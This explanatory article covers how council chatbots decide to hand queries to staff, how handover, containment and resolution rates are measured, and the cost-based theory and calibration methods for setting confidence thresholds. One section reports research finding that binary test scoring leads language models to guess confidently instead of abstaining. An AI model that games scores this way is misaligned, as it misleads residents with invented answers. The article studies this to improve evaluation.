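# Council chatbots that pass queries to a human when unsure: how the handover is evaluated

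## How a council assistant answers, hands over and is counted

A council assistant is a program that answers residents' questions on a council's website, in a messaging app such as WhatsApp, or by phone. British councils use assistants mainly for routine matters such as bin collections, council tax and school admissions. Some assistants choose from replies that staff have already written, and others use a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to write a new reply each time. No assistant can deal with every question, so most can pass a conversation to a member of staff, which is called a handover or escalation. Too many handovers refill the queue that the council bought the assistant to shorten, but too few leave some residents with wrong answers.

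In the strict sense, a handover happens only when a member of staff takes over the conversation. An assistant that declines to answer is abstaining, even if it then reads out a phone number or sends a link, and the resident has to start again somewhere else.

### The path of a question

Suppose a resident rings her council and says, "I've had a letter about my council tax and I can't pay it this month." Software first turns her speech into text. The Ministry of Justice's *PolyAI / Luna*, a transparency record (the standard form in which British public bodies describe their algorithmic tools) from September 2026, gives the fullest public account of the next steps. It covers a phone assistant for the friends and families of people in five prisons. One model assigns the caller's words to an "intent", an entry on a fixed list of things callers want. Another picks out details such as a name or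 address. Explicit rules then determine whether the assistant answers, asks for more information or transfers the call. The response to the council tax caller depends heavily on whether the first model assigns her words to "make a payment" or "difficulty paying".

Errors can start with speech recognition. DWP's *Conversational Platform*, the record for the Department for Work and Pensions' phone assistant, gives a speech recognition success rate of 97% without defining success. The assistant takes about a million calls a month, so if the rate applies per call, recognition fails on about 30,000 of them. DWP says callers are then likely to hear the wrong signposting or reach the wrong team. The Ministry of Justice adds that certain accents, dialects and speech impairments cause difficulty, so these errors probably affect some groups of callers more than others.

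One remedy is to ask callers whether the assistant has the right topic before it transfers them, as Amsterdam's phone assistant does (Municipality of Amsterdam, *PolyAI Voicebot*). But *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025), a survey and interview study of an American city's chatbot for non-emergency requests, found that residents had to confirm the chatbot's interpretation from a long list of options, often over several rounds. The study describes this process as tedious and unnatural.

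After identifying the topic, an assistant with pre-written replies looks up the one that matches. An assistant that generates text usually searches a set of approved pages, fetches the most relevant passages and writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The pages limit what it can answer. South Norfolk and Broadland's *Digital Assistant*, for instance, answers from existing website content and has no access to personal records. An assistant of that kind could tell the caller how instalments work but not what she owes.

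Her call can then go one of five ways:

- A full answer: the assistant explains how to ask for a new payment plan and where to find the form.
- A partial answer: it explains instalments in general and leaves out what to do about this month.
- A clarifying question: it asks whether she wants to pay now or needs help with paying.
- A refusal: it says that it cannot help, perhaps with a phone number.
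- A handover: it puts her through to the council tax team.

### Pre-written and generated replies

Auckland Council's *Council AI tool saves Aucklanders up to nine minutes per request* (2026) presents generated text as more advanced, because the assistant writes a response to the actual question, while older chatbots pick one from a list. Barnet Council's *Ami Chatbot*, a transparency record from January 2025, describes a six-month pilot covering council tax, housing benefits, waste, schools and pest control. The supplier's product can generate text, but Barnet used only the version that selects approved replies because it wanted precision and reliability.

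Lichfield District Council's *Our digital assistant* describes how the council uses both methods. On the phone, live chat and WhatsApp, the assistant matches a query to a reply that the customer services team wrote. Residents who are unhappy with the reply on the phone can choose to speak to staff. In the website's search engine, AI writes summaries from the council's pages, and residents who are unhappy with a summary can switch to a Google search.

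The two kinds of assistant make different errors. With pre-written replies, the typical error is a correct answer to a different question, such as telling a caller who cannot pay how to pay by card. Barnet says its model is "incapable of hallucination", meaning it cannot invent statements, which is fair for a system that only selects approved text. But Barnet also lists among its risks that the chatbot will bring up incorrect or unrelated content or send someone to the wrong page.

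A generated answer can be wrong even when it appears to address exactly what the resident asked. The Local Government Association's *Contact centre chatbot to improve resident satisfaction* gives examples from South Cambridgeshire, where the council and its supplier built an assistant on website and policy documents. Staff testers found that it mixed up the chief executive and the council leader, confused council programmes with similar names, and relied on web pages that were sometimes out of date. Outdated pages can mislead either kind of assistant, but the mix-ups are harder for a resident to catch because nothing in the reply looks out of place. South Cambridgeshire responded with a hybrid assistant that uses predefined conversation flows for sensitive queries.

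Newcastle uses AI in a third way, which needs no handover in much of its service. According to Newcastle City Council's *AWS Contact Centre Services (Amazon Q and Contact Lens)*, a record of August 2026, the software monitors calls and suggests approved information to the member of staff, who is already talking to the resident and decides what to tell them. The risk is instead that staff repeat a bad suggestion, and Newcastle lists over-reliance among its risks. The record adds that a related Amazon product may also run phone and chat menus for self-service and triage, but gives no rule for when those menus pass a resident to a person.

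### What sets off a handover

Most people think of low confidence as the trigger for a handover. The classifier gives its best guess a score, and if the score falls below a cut-off, called the confidence threshold, the system asks again or transfers the call. The Ministry of Justice's assistant transfers a caller when it finds no matching entry in its list of frequent questions, and Amsterdam's does the same when it recognises no topic. None of the documents from Newcastle, Barnet, Lichfield or Bradford gives a threshold. The score only estimates whether the system has identified the topic, so a query with a high score can still get an outdated or unsuitable answer.

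Fixed rules can trigger a handover however confident the assistant is. The Ministry of Justice's assistant transfers a call at once if it detects a trigger word that could relate to a safety concern. The supplier puts rules of this kind in the control software so that they do not depend on the model's behaviour. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reports that the non-emergency line in Norfolk, Virginia, sends any matter that needs police or firefighters to a live operator. A council could write the same kind of rule for homelessness. Such rules are predictable and easy to audit, but they miss cases that nobody anticipated, and the ministry lists failure to detect safeguarding statements as a risk.

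Nearly every service also lets residents ask for a person, and in Lichfield's account this is the only route to staff. It works well for residents who can tell that the reply didn't answer their question, but does little for those who have no reason to doubt a plausible wrong answer.

Signs of distress or vulnerability are a vaguer trigger. Barnet's chatbot can connect a resident to an agent if it "identifies any vulnerabilities". Derby City Council's *Meet Darcie our digital helper* says a call will be passed on if the assistant detects that the caller needs immediate help. Neither council explains what the software looks for. A council tax caller who says "I can't pay it this month" might be in hardship or might only be waiting for late wages.

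The last common trigger is repeated failure. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checkable programs, gives an unusually exact rule: the assistant should hand over once a user has made the same unresolved request at least three times, however worded, not counting turns that add new information. Simpler counters also count meaningless input. *What Students Actually Ask* (2026) examined a university support system that escalated queries after too many skips or too many ambiguous messages. Of the 46 escalations for ambiguity, 25 came from uninterpretable control tokens and contained no real question.

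Annie, Bradford's assistant for adult social care, also uses a counter, but it counts questions. The Local Government Association's *Supporting the ASC front door with AI digital assistants* explains that a person who asks more than four questions probably has a complex situation and needs to talk to a human. Annie then gives the resident a phone number, an email address and a PIN that lets staff open the earlier conversation. The PIN saves the resident from repeating herself, but this is still not a handover because she must contact staff herself. The number of questions also seems a rough measure of complexity, since a resident might ask five easy questions or a single very hard one.

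### When no staff are on duty

Most of these assistants run 24 hours a day, while most contact centres keep shorter hours. Barnet's chatbot can connect a resident to an agent only while staff are on the chat. Buckinghamshire Council's *Other ways to contact us* and Derby's *Council's digital helper Darcie gets next generation upgrade for phone calls* both limit requests for an adviser to opening hours. The same question with the same trigger can therefore lead to a handover at 10am and a refusal at 10pm.

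Bradford's assistant, Annie, holds around 50 conversations a week, and 20% of its use comes outside contact centre hours. A monitoring layer flags possible safeguarding issues for the council to follow up. None of the flagged conversations had turned out to be a safeguarding case, but through the monitoring the council did find people without food or electricity, and it sent food parcels. The Local Government Association does not say how soon staff read flags raised at night, though that delay would be decisive for someone in danger.

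Liverpool City Council's *Luna* describes a phone assistant in New South Wales, Australia, that works only after hours and triages urgent matters such as dog attacks. The council asks people with non-urgent enquiries to ring back during the day.

### Four possible results

Whatever the trigger, each query ends in one of four ways, depending on what the assistant did and what the query needed.

| | The assistant could deal with it correctly | The query needed staff |
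|---|---|---|
| **The assistant kept it** | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly, or otherwise a missed handover |
| **The assistant passed it on** | Unnecessary handover | Needed handover |

An assistant can answer a question correctly and still miss a handover. If a caller asking about her bin day mentions in passing that she is afraid of her partner, the assistant should pass the call to staff, even if it can give her the right day.

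Call logs record whether the assistant kept a query or handed it to staff, but not whether that was the right decision. To find missed handovers, evaluators have to read conversations that the assistant kept and judge whether staff should have taken them. To find unnecessary ones, they have to work out what the assistant would have replied to queries that staff took, for example by running those queries through it afterwards.

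Missed handovers and unnecessary handovers also need separate counts. *SCOPE* marks a conversation as correct if the assistant handed over only when it should have, and marks both kinds of error as false. When labels like this are averaged over ordinary traffic, a poor system can get a high score. If five conversations in a hundred need staff, an assistant that never hands over scores 95%.

Councils' published information about testing mostly concerns the top row of the table. Barnet says that on average its chatbot ends up correctly answering 90% of the queries it has content for. At the time, the chatbot read 159 of the 1,659 pages on the council's website, and the figure excludes queries those pages don't cover, where a handover is most needed. South Cambridgeshire set a target of 90% accuracy and reports 93%, but the published account does not describe the test questions or identify who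 marked the answers. For Bradford, the Local Government Association reports a satisfaction rate of 74% and repeated rounds of testing with staff and client groups that refined how Annie communicates, but it gives no accuracy figure. Lichfield says it regularly reviews its tools for accuracy but publishes no results. Newcastle does not assess model performance directly and leaves that testing to Amazon. The Ministry of Justice comes closest to the right measure, since it lists an "appropriate escalation rate" among the typical metrics for its assistant, but it does not publish the value.

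### Deflection, containment and resolution

Services tend to report one of three rates instead of those four results. People often use the rates' names interchangeably, although the rates can differ widely for the same calls.

The deflection rate is the share of contacts that do not reach staff. DWP defines deflection narrowly, as moving a caller to another channel such as a website, and calls it the most effective way to reduce costs. It uses a separate term, self-service, for queries that the phone system answers. The trade uses deflection more broadly. Fini's *Chatbot containment rate*, a supplier's glossary, counts every contact that never reached a human queue, even a visit to a help page where no chat began. Some counts also include people who gave up.

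The containment rate is the share of conversations with the assistant that end without staff taking over. USPS OIG's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), a paper by the inspector general of the United States Postal Service, shows the weakness of this measure. Containment on the postal service's phone line rose from 62% in the 2018 fiscal year to 78% in the first eight months of fiscal 2021, but the service did not report how many of those callers hung up before they got what they needed. The inspector general recommended separate rates for completed and abandoned calls, and management agreed.

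The resolution rate is the share of conversations in which the resident's need was met. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the American tax authority, argued for this standard when the authority proposed a new measure. It said the measure must capture whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved, not just how many people reached an agent or a chatbot.

On Monday the assistant classifies the council tax caller's request as "make a payment" and texts her a link to the payment page, and she hangs up. On Thursday she rings the number on her bill, which bypasses the assistant, and a member of staff sets up a payment plan.

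| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | One conversation with the assistant, with no staff involved | 100% |
| Deflection | Two contacts with the council, one of which reached staff | 50% |
| Resolution | One conversation with the assistant, which did not meet her need | 0% |

A council that looked only at Monday would also record 100% deflection. If the assistant had recognised the problem and put her through at once, containment and deflection would both have been zero, and she would have had her payment plan three days earlier.

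Renfrewshire Council reported its phone assistant's containment rate, the share of calls not transferred to staff, as if it were a resolution rate. Futurescot's *Council implements over 150 changes to AI-powered customer call handling service* gives the council's figures for one December, when the assistant handled 18,791 calls. It transferred 64% of them to staff, and the council's report said that the other 36% of callers received the answer they were looking for. Those two groups account for every call, so the figures don't allow for anyone who gave up or took away a wrong answer. A councillor, Graeme Clark, objected that the figures seemed to indicate a perfect service, "which was really not the case". Derby is clearer, saying only that about half of its assistant's calls went on to staff.

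One of two practical ways to measure resolution more closely is to read the conversations. *User Interactions With a Municipality Chatbot* (2023) examined 2,663 dialogues from six Norwegian municipalities. In that study, 68% of the chatbot's replies were judged relevant, and 66% of dialogues were judged to have offered help that the resident likely used. The second figure is an inference, since a transcript rarely shows what a person did next.

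The other way is to check for repeat contact, where the same person gets in touch about the same matter within a set period. This would have caught the council tax caller if the council could link her Monday and Thursday calls across two phone lines. The period also needs to be long enough, because a wrong answer about council tax may only come to light with the next bill. Lichfield's phone and chat system deletes what residents tell it after 30 days, so a check that relied on the assistant's own records could not look back any further.

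## Theory: when handing over costs less than answering

An unnecessary handover takes a few minutes of staff time. A wrong answer may do no harm if the resident spots it, or she may lose a discount, a school place or a tenancy. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a rule based on this difference for when an assistant should hand over.

### The cost rule

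Let c_l be the cost of a handover (l for labour) and c_w the cost of a wrong answer, and let p be the probability that the assistant's answer would be right. Assume for now that a right answer costs nothing and that staff are always right. Handing over then costs c_l for certain, while answering costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Handing over is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

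The right-hand side of the second inequality is the confidence threshold. If a handover costs £5 and a wrong answer £50, the threshold is 1 − 5/50, or 90%. At 85% confidence an answer costs £7.50 on average, so the assistant should hand over, and at 95% it costs £2.50, so the assistant should answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the assistant's probabilities are accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so £10 and £100 would also give 90%.

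Staff make mistakes too. If they are right with probability h, a handover costs c_l plus (1 − h) × c_w, and the comparison becomes

c_l + (1 − h) × c_w < (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as p < h − c_l/c_w.

If staff are right 95% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 90% to 85%. The assistant should answer more queries itself when staff are less reliable.

The value of h also varies by query. If only staff can see the resident's account, h is high and p is close to zero for "how much do I owe?" For a question about which plastics go in which bin, staff may look up the same web page as the chatbot, in which case a handover gains little.

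### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule is much older than chatbots. Chow (1957) worked on machines that read printed characters, and treated recognition as a decision problem in which the machine could reject a character instead of naming it. He proposed either minimising the expected loss from the machine's decisions or minimising its error rate for a given rejection rate. The second goal is close to the one a council sets with a deflection target.

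Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described the best rejection rule and how errors trade off against rejections. He also found that, if the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. A council would only need to count the queries its assistant hands over at each confidence threshold, without marking any answers. But the probabilities are often wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A council could set a threshold for each topic if its assistant were overconfident about, say, housing benefit but not bins.

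El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out definitions that later work still uses. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier accepts, and risk is its average loss on those cases. They also found that in some situations, a linear classifier can guarantee no errors only by rejecting everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, sought a weaker guarantee. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the network rejects as many cases as it must to stay within that rate with high probability.

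Most of this work does not model what happens after a query is rejected. *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, mentions routing a call to a customer representative as one form of rejection, but most of its analysis gives every rejection the same fixed penalty. Its main contribution is to learn the classifier and a separate rejection rule together, because a cut-off on the classifier's score can miss a region that should be rejected. A council sets a similar rule by hand when it sends every homelessness query to staff, whatever the classifier's score.

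In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) considered what happens after a model rejects a case, an approach they called learning to defer. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and would normally pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the human does equally well on every case. The same reasoning applies to fairness. If staff treat one group of residents worse than the assistant does, handing that group over more often makes the whole service less fair. Madras and colleagues tested the method on partly synthetic data because records of real decisions were hard to obtain.

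The version with h follows from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. When only errors carry a penalty, their best policy defers if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. A charge for each use of the expert lowers the threshold by c_l/c_w. They also argue for taking the expert into account when training the classifier. In their illustration, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and a simple classifier trained on everyone does badly on both. It does better when trained to concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A council that followed this advice would improve its assistant first on topics where staff are slow or often wrong, even if other topics bring in more calls.

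### A deflection target in numbers

In an example with invented figures, an assistant receives 1,000 queries. Its confidence is calibrated, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A handover costs £5, a wrong answer costs £50, and staff are always right.

| Confidence | Queries | Wrong answers if the assistant keeps them | Average cost of answering one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 400 | 8 | £1 |
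| 92% | 200 | 16 | £4 |
| 80% | 150 | 30 | £10 |
| 60% | 150 | 60 | £20 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 | £35 |

Answering is cheaper than a £5 handover only in the top two bands, so the best policy is for the chatbot to answer those 600 queries and hand over the other 400. The next table compares this policy with the alternatives. Its last column gives the range of error costs for which each level of coverage would be the cheapest of the six.

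| Coverage | Handovers | Wrong answers | Total cost | Cheapest if a wrong answer costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | £5,000 | more than £250 |
| 40% | 600 | 8 | £3,400 | £62.50 to £250 |
| 60% | 400 | 24 | £3,200 | £25 to £62.50 |
| 75% | 250 | 54 | £3,950 | £12.50 to £25 |
| 90% | 100 | 114 | £6,200 | about £7 to £12.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 184 | £9,200 | less than about £7 |

Now suppose the council sets a deflection target of 90%. To meet it, the assistant has to keep another 300 queries. That saves £1,500 of staff time but adds 90 wrong answers, which cost £4,500. The total rises from £3,200 to £6,200, nearly double, and is higher than the £5,000 it would cost to send every query to staff. (If some of the residents with wrong answers ring back and reach staff, the council also misses its target.)

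A 90% target would be right if a wrong answer cost between about £7 and £12.50, so anyone who sets that target is putting a price on errors, probably without knowing it.

If a wrong answer costs £500, the threshold rises to 99% and every query should go to staff, even those the assistant would get right 98% of the time. This result depends heavily on the assumption that staff are always right. If they are right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 94% and the assistant should answer queries in the top band, where it makes fewer mistakes than staff.

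The example also assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that costs rise as confidence moves further above or below the true accuracy. If the assistant overstated its confidence by 12 points, it would treat the 80% band as 92%, answer those queries itself, and raise the total cost to £3,950. If it understated its confidence by 12 points, it would rate even its best answers as only 86% likely to be right and hand over every query, at a total cost of £5,000.

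### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots the share of answers that are wrong at each level of coverage. In the example, the share is 2% at 40% coverage, 4% at 60%, 7.2% at 75%, 12.7% at 90% and 18.4% when the assistant answers everything. At 75% coverage, the assistant gives 750 answers and 54 are wrong, which is 7.2% because queries it hands over do not count.

The curve slopes upwards because the assistant tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If it chose queries to hand over at random, 18.4% of its answers would be wrong at every level of coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, uses the flat line that random selection produces as its baseline. With random handovers, fewer residents would get wrong answers, but only because the assistant would answer fewer residents.

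To compare whole curves, researchers often use the area under them:

AURC = ∫₀¹ R(φ) dφ

Here φ is coverage and R(φ) is the risk, meaning the share of answers that are wrong at that coverage. The area is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is about 0.054 for the invented assistant, compared with 0.184 for random handovers.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that this area gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence, because those errors count at almost every level of coverage, including low levels where they are divided by few answers. They propose dividing wrong answers by all queries instead of only the answered ones. For the invented assistant, this gives 54 out of 1,000, or 5.4%, at 75% coverage, and an average of about 38 undetected wrong answers per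 1,000 queries. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, switching to their measure substantially changed the rankings on five.

Both error rates are useful to a council. Dividing wrong answers by all answers gives the chance that the reply a resident is reading is wrong, and dividing them by all queries gives the share of residents the assistant misleads. But the second rate falls whenever the assistant hands over more queries, even if it picks them at random, so it means little without the coverage, which is the share of queries the assistant answers.

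A council cannot tell from either area where to set its threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the area under the curve is the expected performance if the target coverage is picked at random, which no service does. The area is useful for comparing two assistants or two ways of estimating confidence. To choose a threshold, a council has to look at particular points on the curve and take the costs into account.

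### When there are too few staff

The cost rule lets an assistant hand over whenever that costs less than answering, but a contact centre has limited staff. Suppose staff can take 300 of the 1,000 queries, although the rule would send them 400. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on classifiers that can abstain, describes an earlier model by Pietraszek that fits this case. The model caps the share of cases the classifier may reject and minimises the cost of errors on the rest.

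The assistant should then hand over the queries with the highest expected losses. In the example these are the 100 at 30% confidence, the 150 at 60%, and 50 of the 150 at 80%. The total cost is £3,700, so the shortage of staff costs £500.

Franc and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whether one sets a penalty for rejection, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage, the best policy compares the expected loss on each query with a single cut-off. When several queries fall exactly on the cut-off, the policy may choose among them at random, as when the assistant hands over a third of the 80% band. A shortage of staff therefore moves the cut-off without changing which queries should be handed over first.

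One can think of the shortage as an extra charge, because a resident who gets through to staff takes a place from someone else. If the charge is λ, the rule becomes

p < 1 − (c_l + λ)/c_w.

In the example, λ is £5. Handing over one more query from the 80% band would avoid £10 of expected error cost and use £5 of staff time, so the council loses £5 for each such query that staff cannot take. Adding this charge to the staff cost lowers the threshold to 1 − 10/50, or 80%. The charge is also the most it would be worth paying per query, on top of the usual £5, for extra staff time.

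The threshold should therefore be highest when staff are free and fall as the queue builds. Out of hours, the cost of a handover includes the wait until morning. If that wait costs the resident the equivalent of £15, a handover costs £20 in all and the threshold falls to 60%. But people who ring at the busiest times then get more wrong answers. A callback list might be a better response to a short peak, since it delays the handover without cancelling it.

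A deflection target and a staff shortage are mathematically alike because both fix the share of queries the chatbot answers itself. But the target still applies after the queue clears and the shortage ends, so it keeps queries from staff who are free to take them.

### Scores that reward guessing

The theory so far assumes that the assistant is designed only to keep costs down, but the language model inside it comes from developers who judge their models largely by test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is one reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. A guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes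 abstains.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten well-known tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth may give partial credit, but it can still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Retrieval-augmented generation does not remove the problem, because the tests still reward guessing when the search finds no clear answer. The proof about scoring is simple and hard to dispute. Kalai and colleagues also argue that test scores are what keeps models guessing in everyday use, which is plausible but not an experimental result.

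Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the test's instructions. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and for 90% it is 9. For 75% it is 3, although the paper prints 2.

This is the cost rule in another form. Compared with a handover, a right answer saves c_l and a wrong one costs an extra c_w − c_l. If a handover costs £5 and a wrong answer costs £50, a right answer saves £5 and a wrong one adds £45. The ratio of 45 to 5 is 9, which is the penalty for a 90% threshold.

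The next table scores the invented assistant in three ways. The first, like a containment rate, gives a point for every query the assistant doesn't hand over, whether its answer is right or wrong.

| Coverage | One point per query kept | One point per right answer | One point per right answer, minus nine per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 576 | 360 |
| 75% | 750 | 696 | 210 |
| 90% | 900 | 786 | −240 |
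| 100% | 1,000 | 816 | −840 |

The policies rank in the same order in the first two columns, with answering everything at the top. The order is reversed in the third column, where each point represents a saving of £5 compared with sending every query to staff.

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but they consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the application and its users. A council, however, knows which services its assistant covers and can set a different penalty for each. It would still have to check that the model follows the rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that, by default, models behaved as if they had thresholds from 53% to above 100%.

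### Whose costs, and who measures them

Using a single cost of £50 per error ignores large differences between services. Suppose a wrong answer costs £10 for a question about a bin day and £500 for one about homelessness. If a handover costs £5, the confidence thresholds for answering are 50% for the bin question and 99% for the homelessness question. The assistant should therefore answer the bin question at 60% confidence and hand over the homelessness question at 98%, but a uniform threshold of 90% would reverse both decisions. If staff can take only one of the two, they should take the homelessness question, because the expected loss from letting the assistant answer it is £10, compared with £4 for the bin question.

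Much of the cost of an error also falls on residents. Suppose the council bears £10 of the £50, mostly in repeat calls and corrections, and the resident bears the other £40 in lost money, time and worry. A council that counted only its own costs would set its threshold at 50% and choose 90% coverage.

| | 60% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the council | £2,240 | £1,640 |
| Cost to residents | £960 | £4,560 |
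| Total | £3,200 | £6,200 |

The council saves £600 and its residents lose £3,600. A 90% deflection target can therefore help the contact centre's budget while leaving the district as a whole worse off. Handovers also take up residents' time, because they have to wait on hold. If the time lost in a typical wait is valued at £4, a handover costs £9 and the threshold falls to 82%, so counting residents' costs does not always favour more handovers.

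The rule also considers only answering and handing over, but an assistant can ask a clarifying question, which takes a few seconds and may raise p a great deal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot handle a question whose meaning depends on something the user has not said, such as "I can't pay it this month". Fixed safeguarding rules also have to override the threshold, so the assistant should sometimes hand over a query even when p is high.

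c_w is the hardest number to find. British councils mostly publish accuracy, satisfaction and containment rates for their assistants, and none of these measures the cost of an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list their assumption that costs are known and fixed as a limitation of their work. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of a rejection is hard to set when it is in different units from the cost of an error, as staff minutes and a lost tenancy are.

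A council can cap the error rate instead of putting a price on each error, as South Cambridgeshire did with its target of 90% accuracy. But such a target applies to the average answer, so very safe answers can make up for very risky ones. The invented assistant could answer 820 of its 1,000 queries and still be right 90% of the time, even though 70 of those answers would each have only a 60% chance of being right. At £50 per error, the total cost would be £5,000, the same as having no assistant. If staff are always right, the losses from wrong answers cancel out the savings from right ones whenever average accuracy only equals the confidence threshold.

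A rough estimate of c_w would often be enough. In the example, 60% coverage is the cheapest of the six options for any error cost between £25 and £62.50. The council could make a rough estimate by following up a sample of wrong answers to find out what each one cost the resident and how much staff time it took to put right.

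## Measuring how unsure the assistant is

The cost rule compares p, the probability that an answer is right, with a threshold. Nobody can observe p for a single query, so the assistant must estimate it from signals such as the probabilities inside the language model or how much its answers vary across ten attempts at the same question. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) sorts such methods by how many times they run the model and what access to it they need. Both matter to a council, because repeated runs keep callers waiting and a supplier may not reveal what happens inside its model.

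| Signal | Extra work per query | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the words | None | A model that reveals them |
| Stated confidence | Almost none | Any model |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Often ten answers instead of one | A way to compare meanings |
| Sufficiency of the retrieved passages | One check | A model to do the checking |
| Verification of the answer | One or more checks | A second model, or a second run of the first |
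| Speech-recognition confidence | None | A recogniser that reveals its scores |

### Scoring a signal

To score a signal, someone has to mark a set of answers right or wrong. Suppose staff have marked 300 answers, and the assistant gave each answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 10 points |
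| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | None |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and n is the total. The example gives 200/300 × 10 + 100/300 × 0, or 6.7 points. The result can change with how evaluators draw the bands, which is why ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower scores are better.

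The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the right answer has higher confidence in 36% of pairs and ties in another 50%, so the AUROC is 0.61.

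Accuracy at fixed coverage is the simplest measure for a council. It is the share of the assistant's answers that are correct when it answers a set share of queries and passes the rest to a human. Suppose the assistant receives 300 queries and has 90% confidence in its answers to 200 of them. If it answers only those 200, its coverage is 67% and its accuracy is 80%. If it answers all 300, its accuracy is 73%.

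A signal can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If the assistant had given a confidence of 73% to every one of the 300 answers, its calibration error would be almost zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the signal would be useless for choosing what to hand over. If it had instead given 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but the calibration error would be roughly 25 points and a threshold of 90% would let every wrong answer through.

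The second fault is much easier to repair. Staff can mark some past answers, find that the ones this assistant scores at 95% are wrong, and move the threshold to 97%. If the signal gives every answer the same score, no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a real case of good order and poor calibration. On one set of questions, a small model's semantic entropy (a measure of disagreement among repeated answers, explained below) had an AUROC of 0.77 and a calibration error of 45 points.

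AUROC can also be high when the most confident answers are no more accurate than average. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 10 of those have the highest confidence while the other 90 have the lowest. The AUROC is 0.9, which looks good. But the lowest error rate that any threshold can reach is 10 in 910, or 1.1%. Raising the threshold further increases the error rate, because it removes the right answers before the 10 remaining wrong ones. Among the 100 most confident answers, 10% are wrong, the same as with no threshold.

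Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found a similar pattern when Ministral 8B, a small open model, answered biomedical questions. With entropy-based signals alone, no threshold brought the error rate down to 15% unless the model refused nearly every question. They therefore recommend judging a signal at the error rate a service wants. So a council could ask suppliers for accuracy at a stated coverage as well as an AUROC.

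### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over an answer gives a confidence score without running the model again. But the average covers every word, including those that carry no fact. In "Your first instalment is due on 1 April", a low probability for the date may barely change the score. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that got only the year wrong when the correct answer to a finance question was 15 December 2022.

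The probability of the second most likely token can help, since a close second choice at the decisive digit warns that the assistant may be unsure. Suppliers don't always provide this probability. The interface to GPT-5.4, one of the models Pawar and colleagues tested, returned the probability of only one candidate for each token.

Asking the model for its confidence works with any supplier's model. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three ways to ask. The model can give one confidence figure with its answer, give two candidate answers with a probability for each, or spread 100% over a list of candidates that includes "none of the above". A single figure is the easiest to use, but it may not take other possible answers into account.

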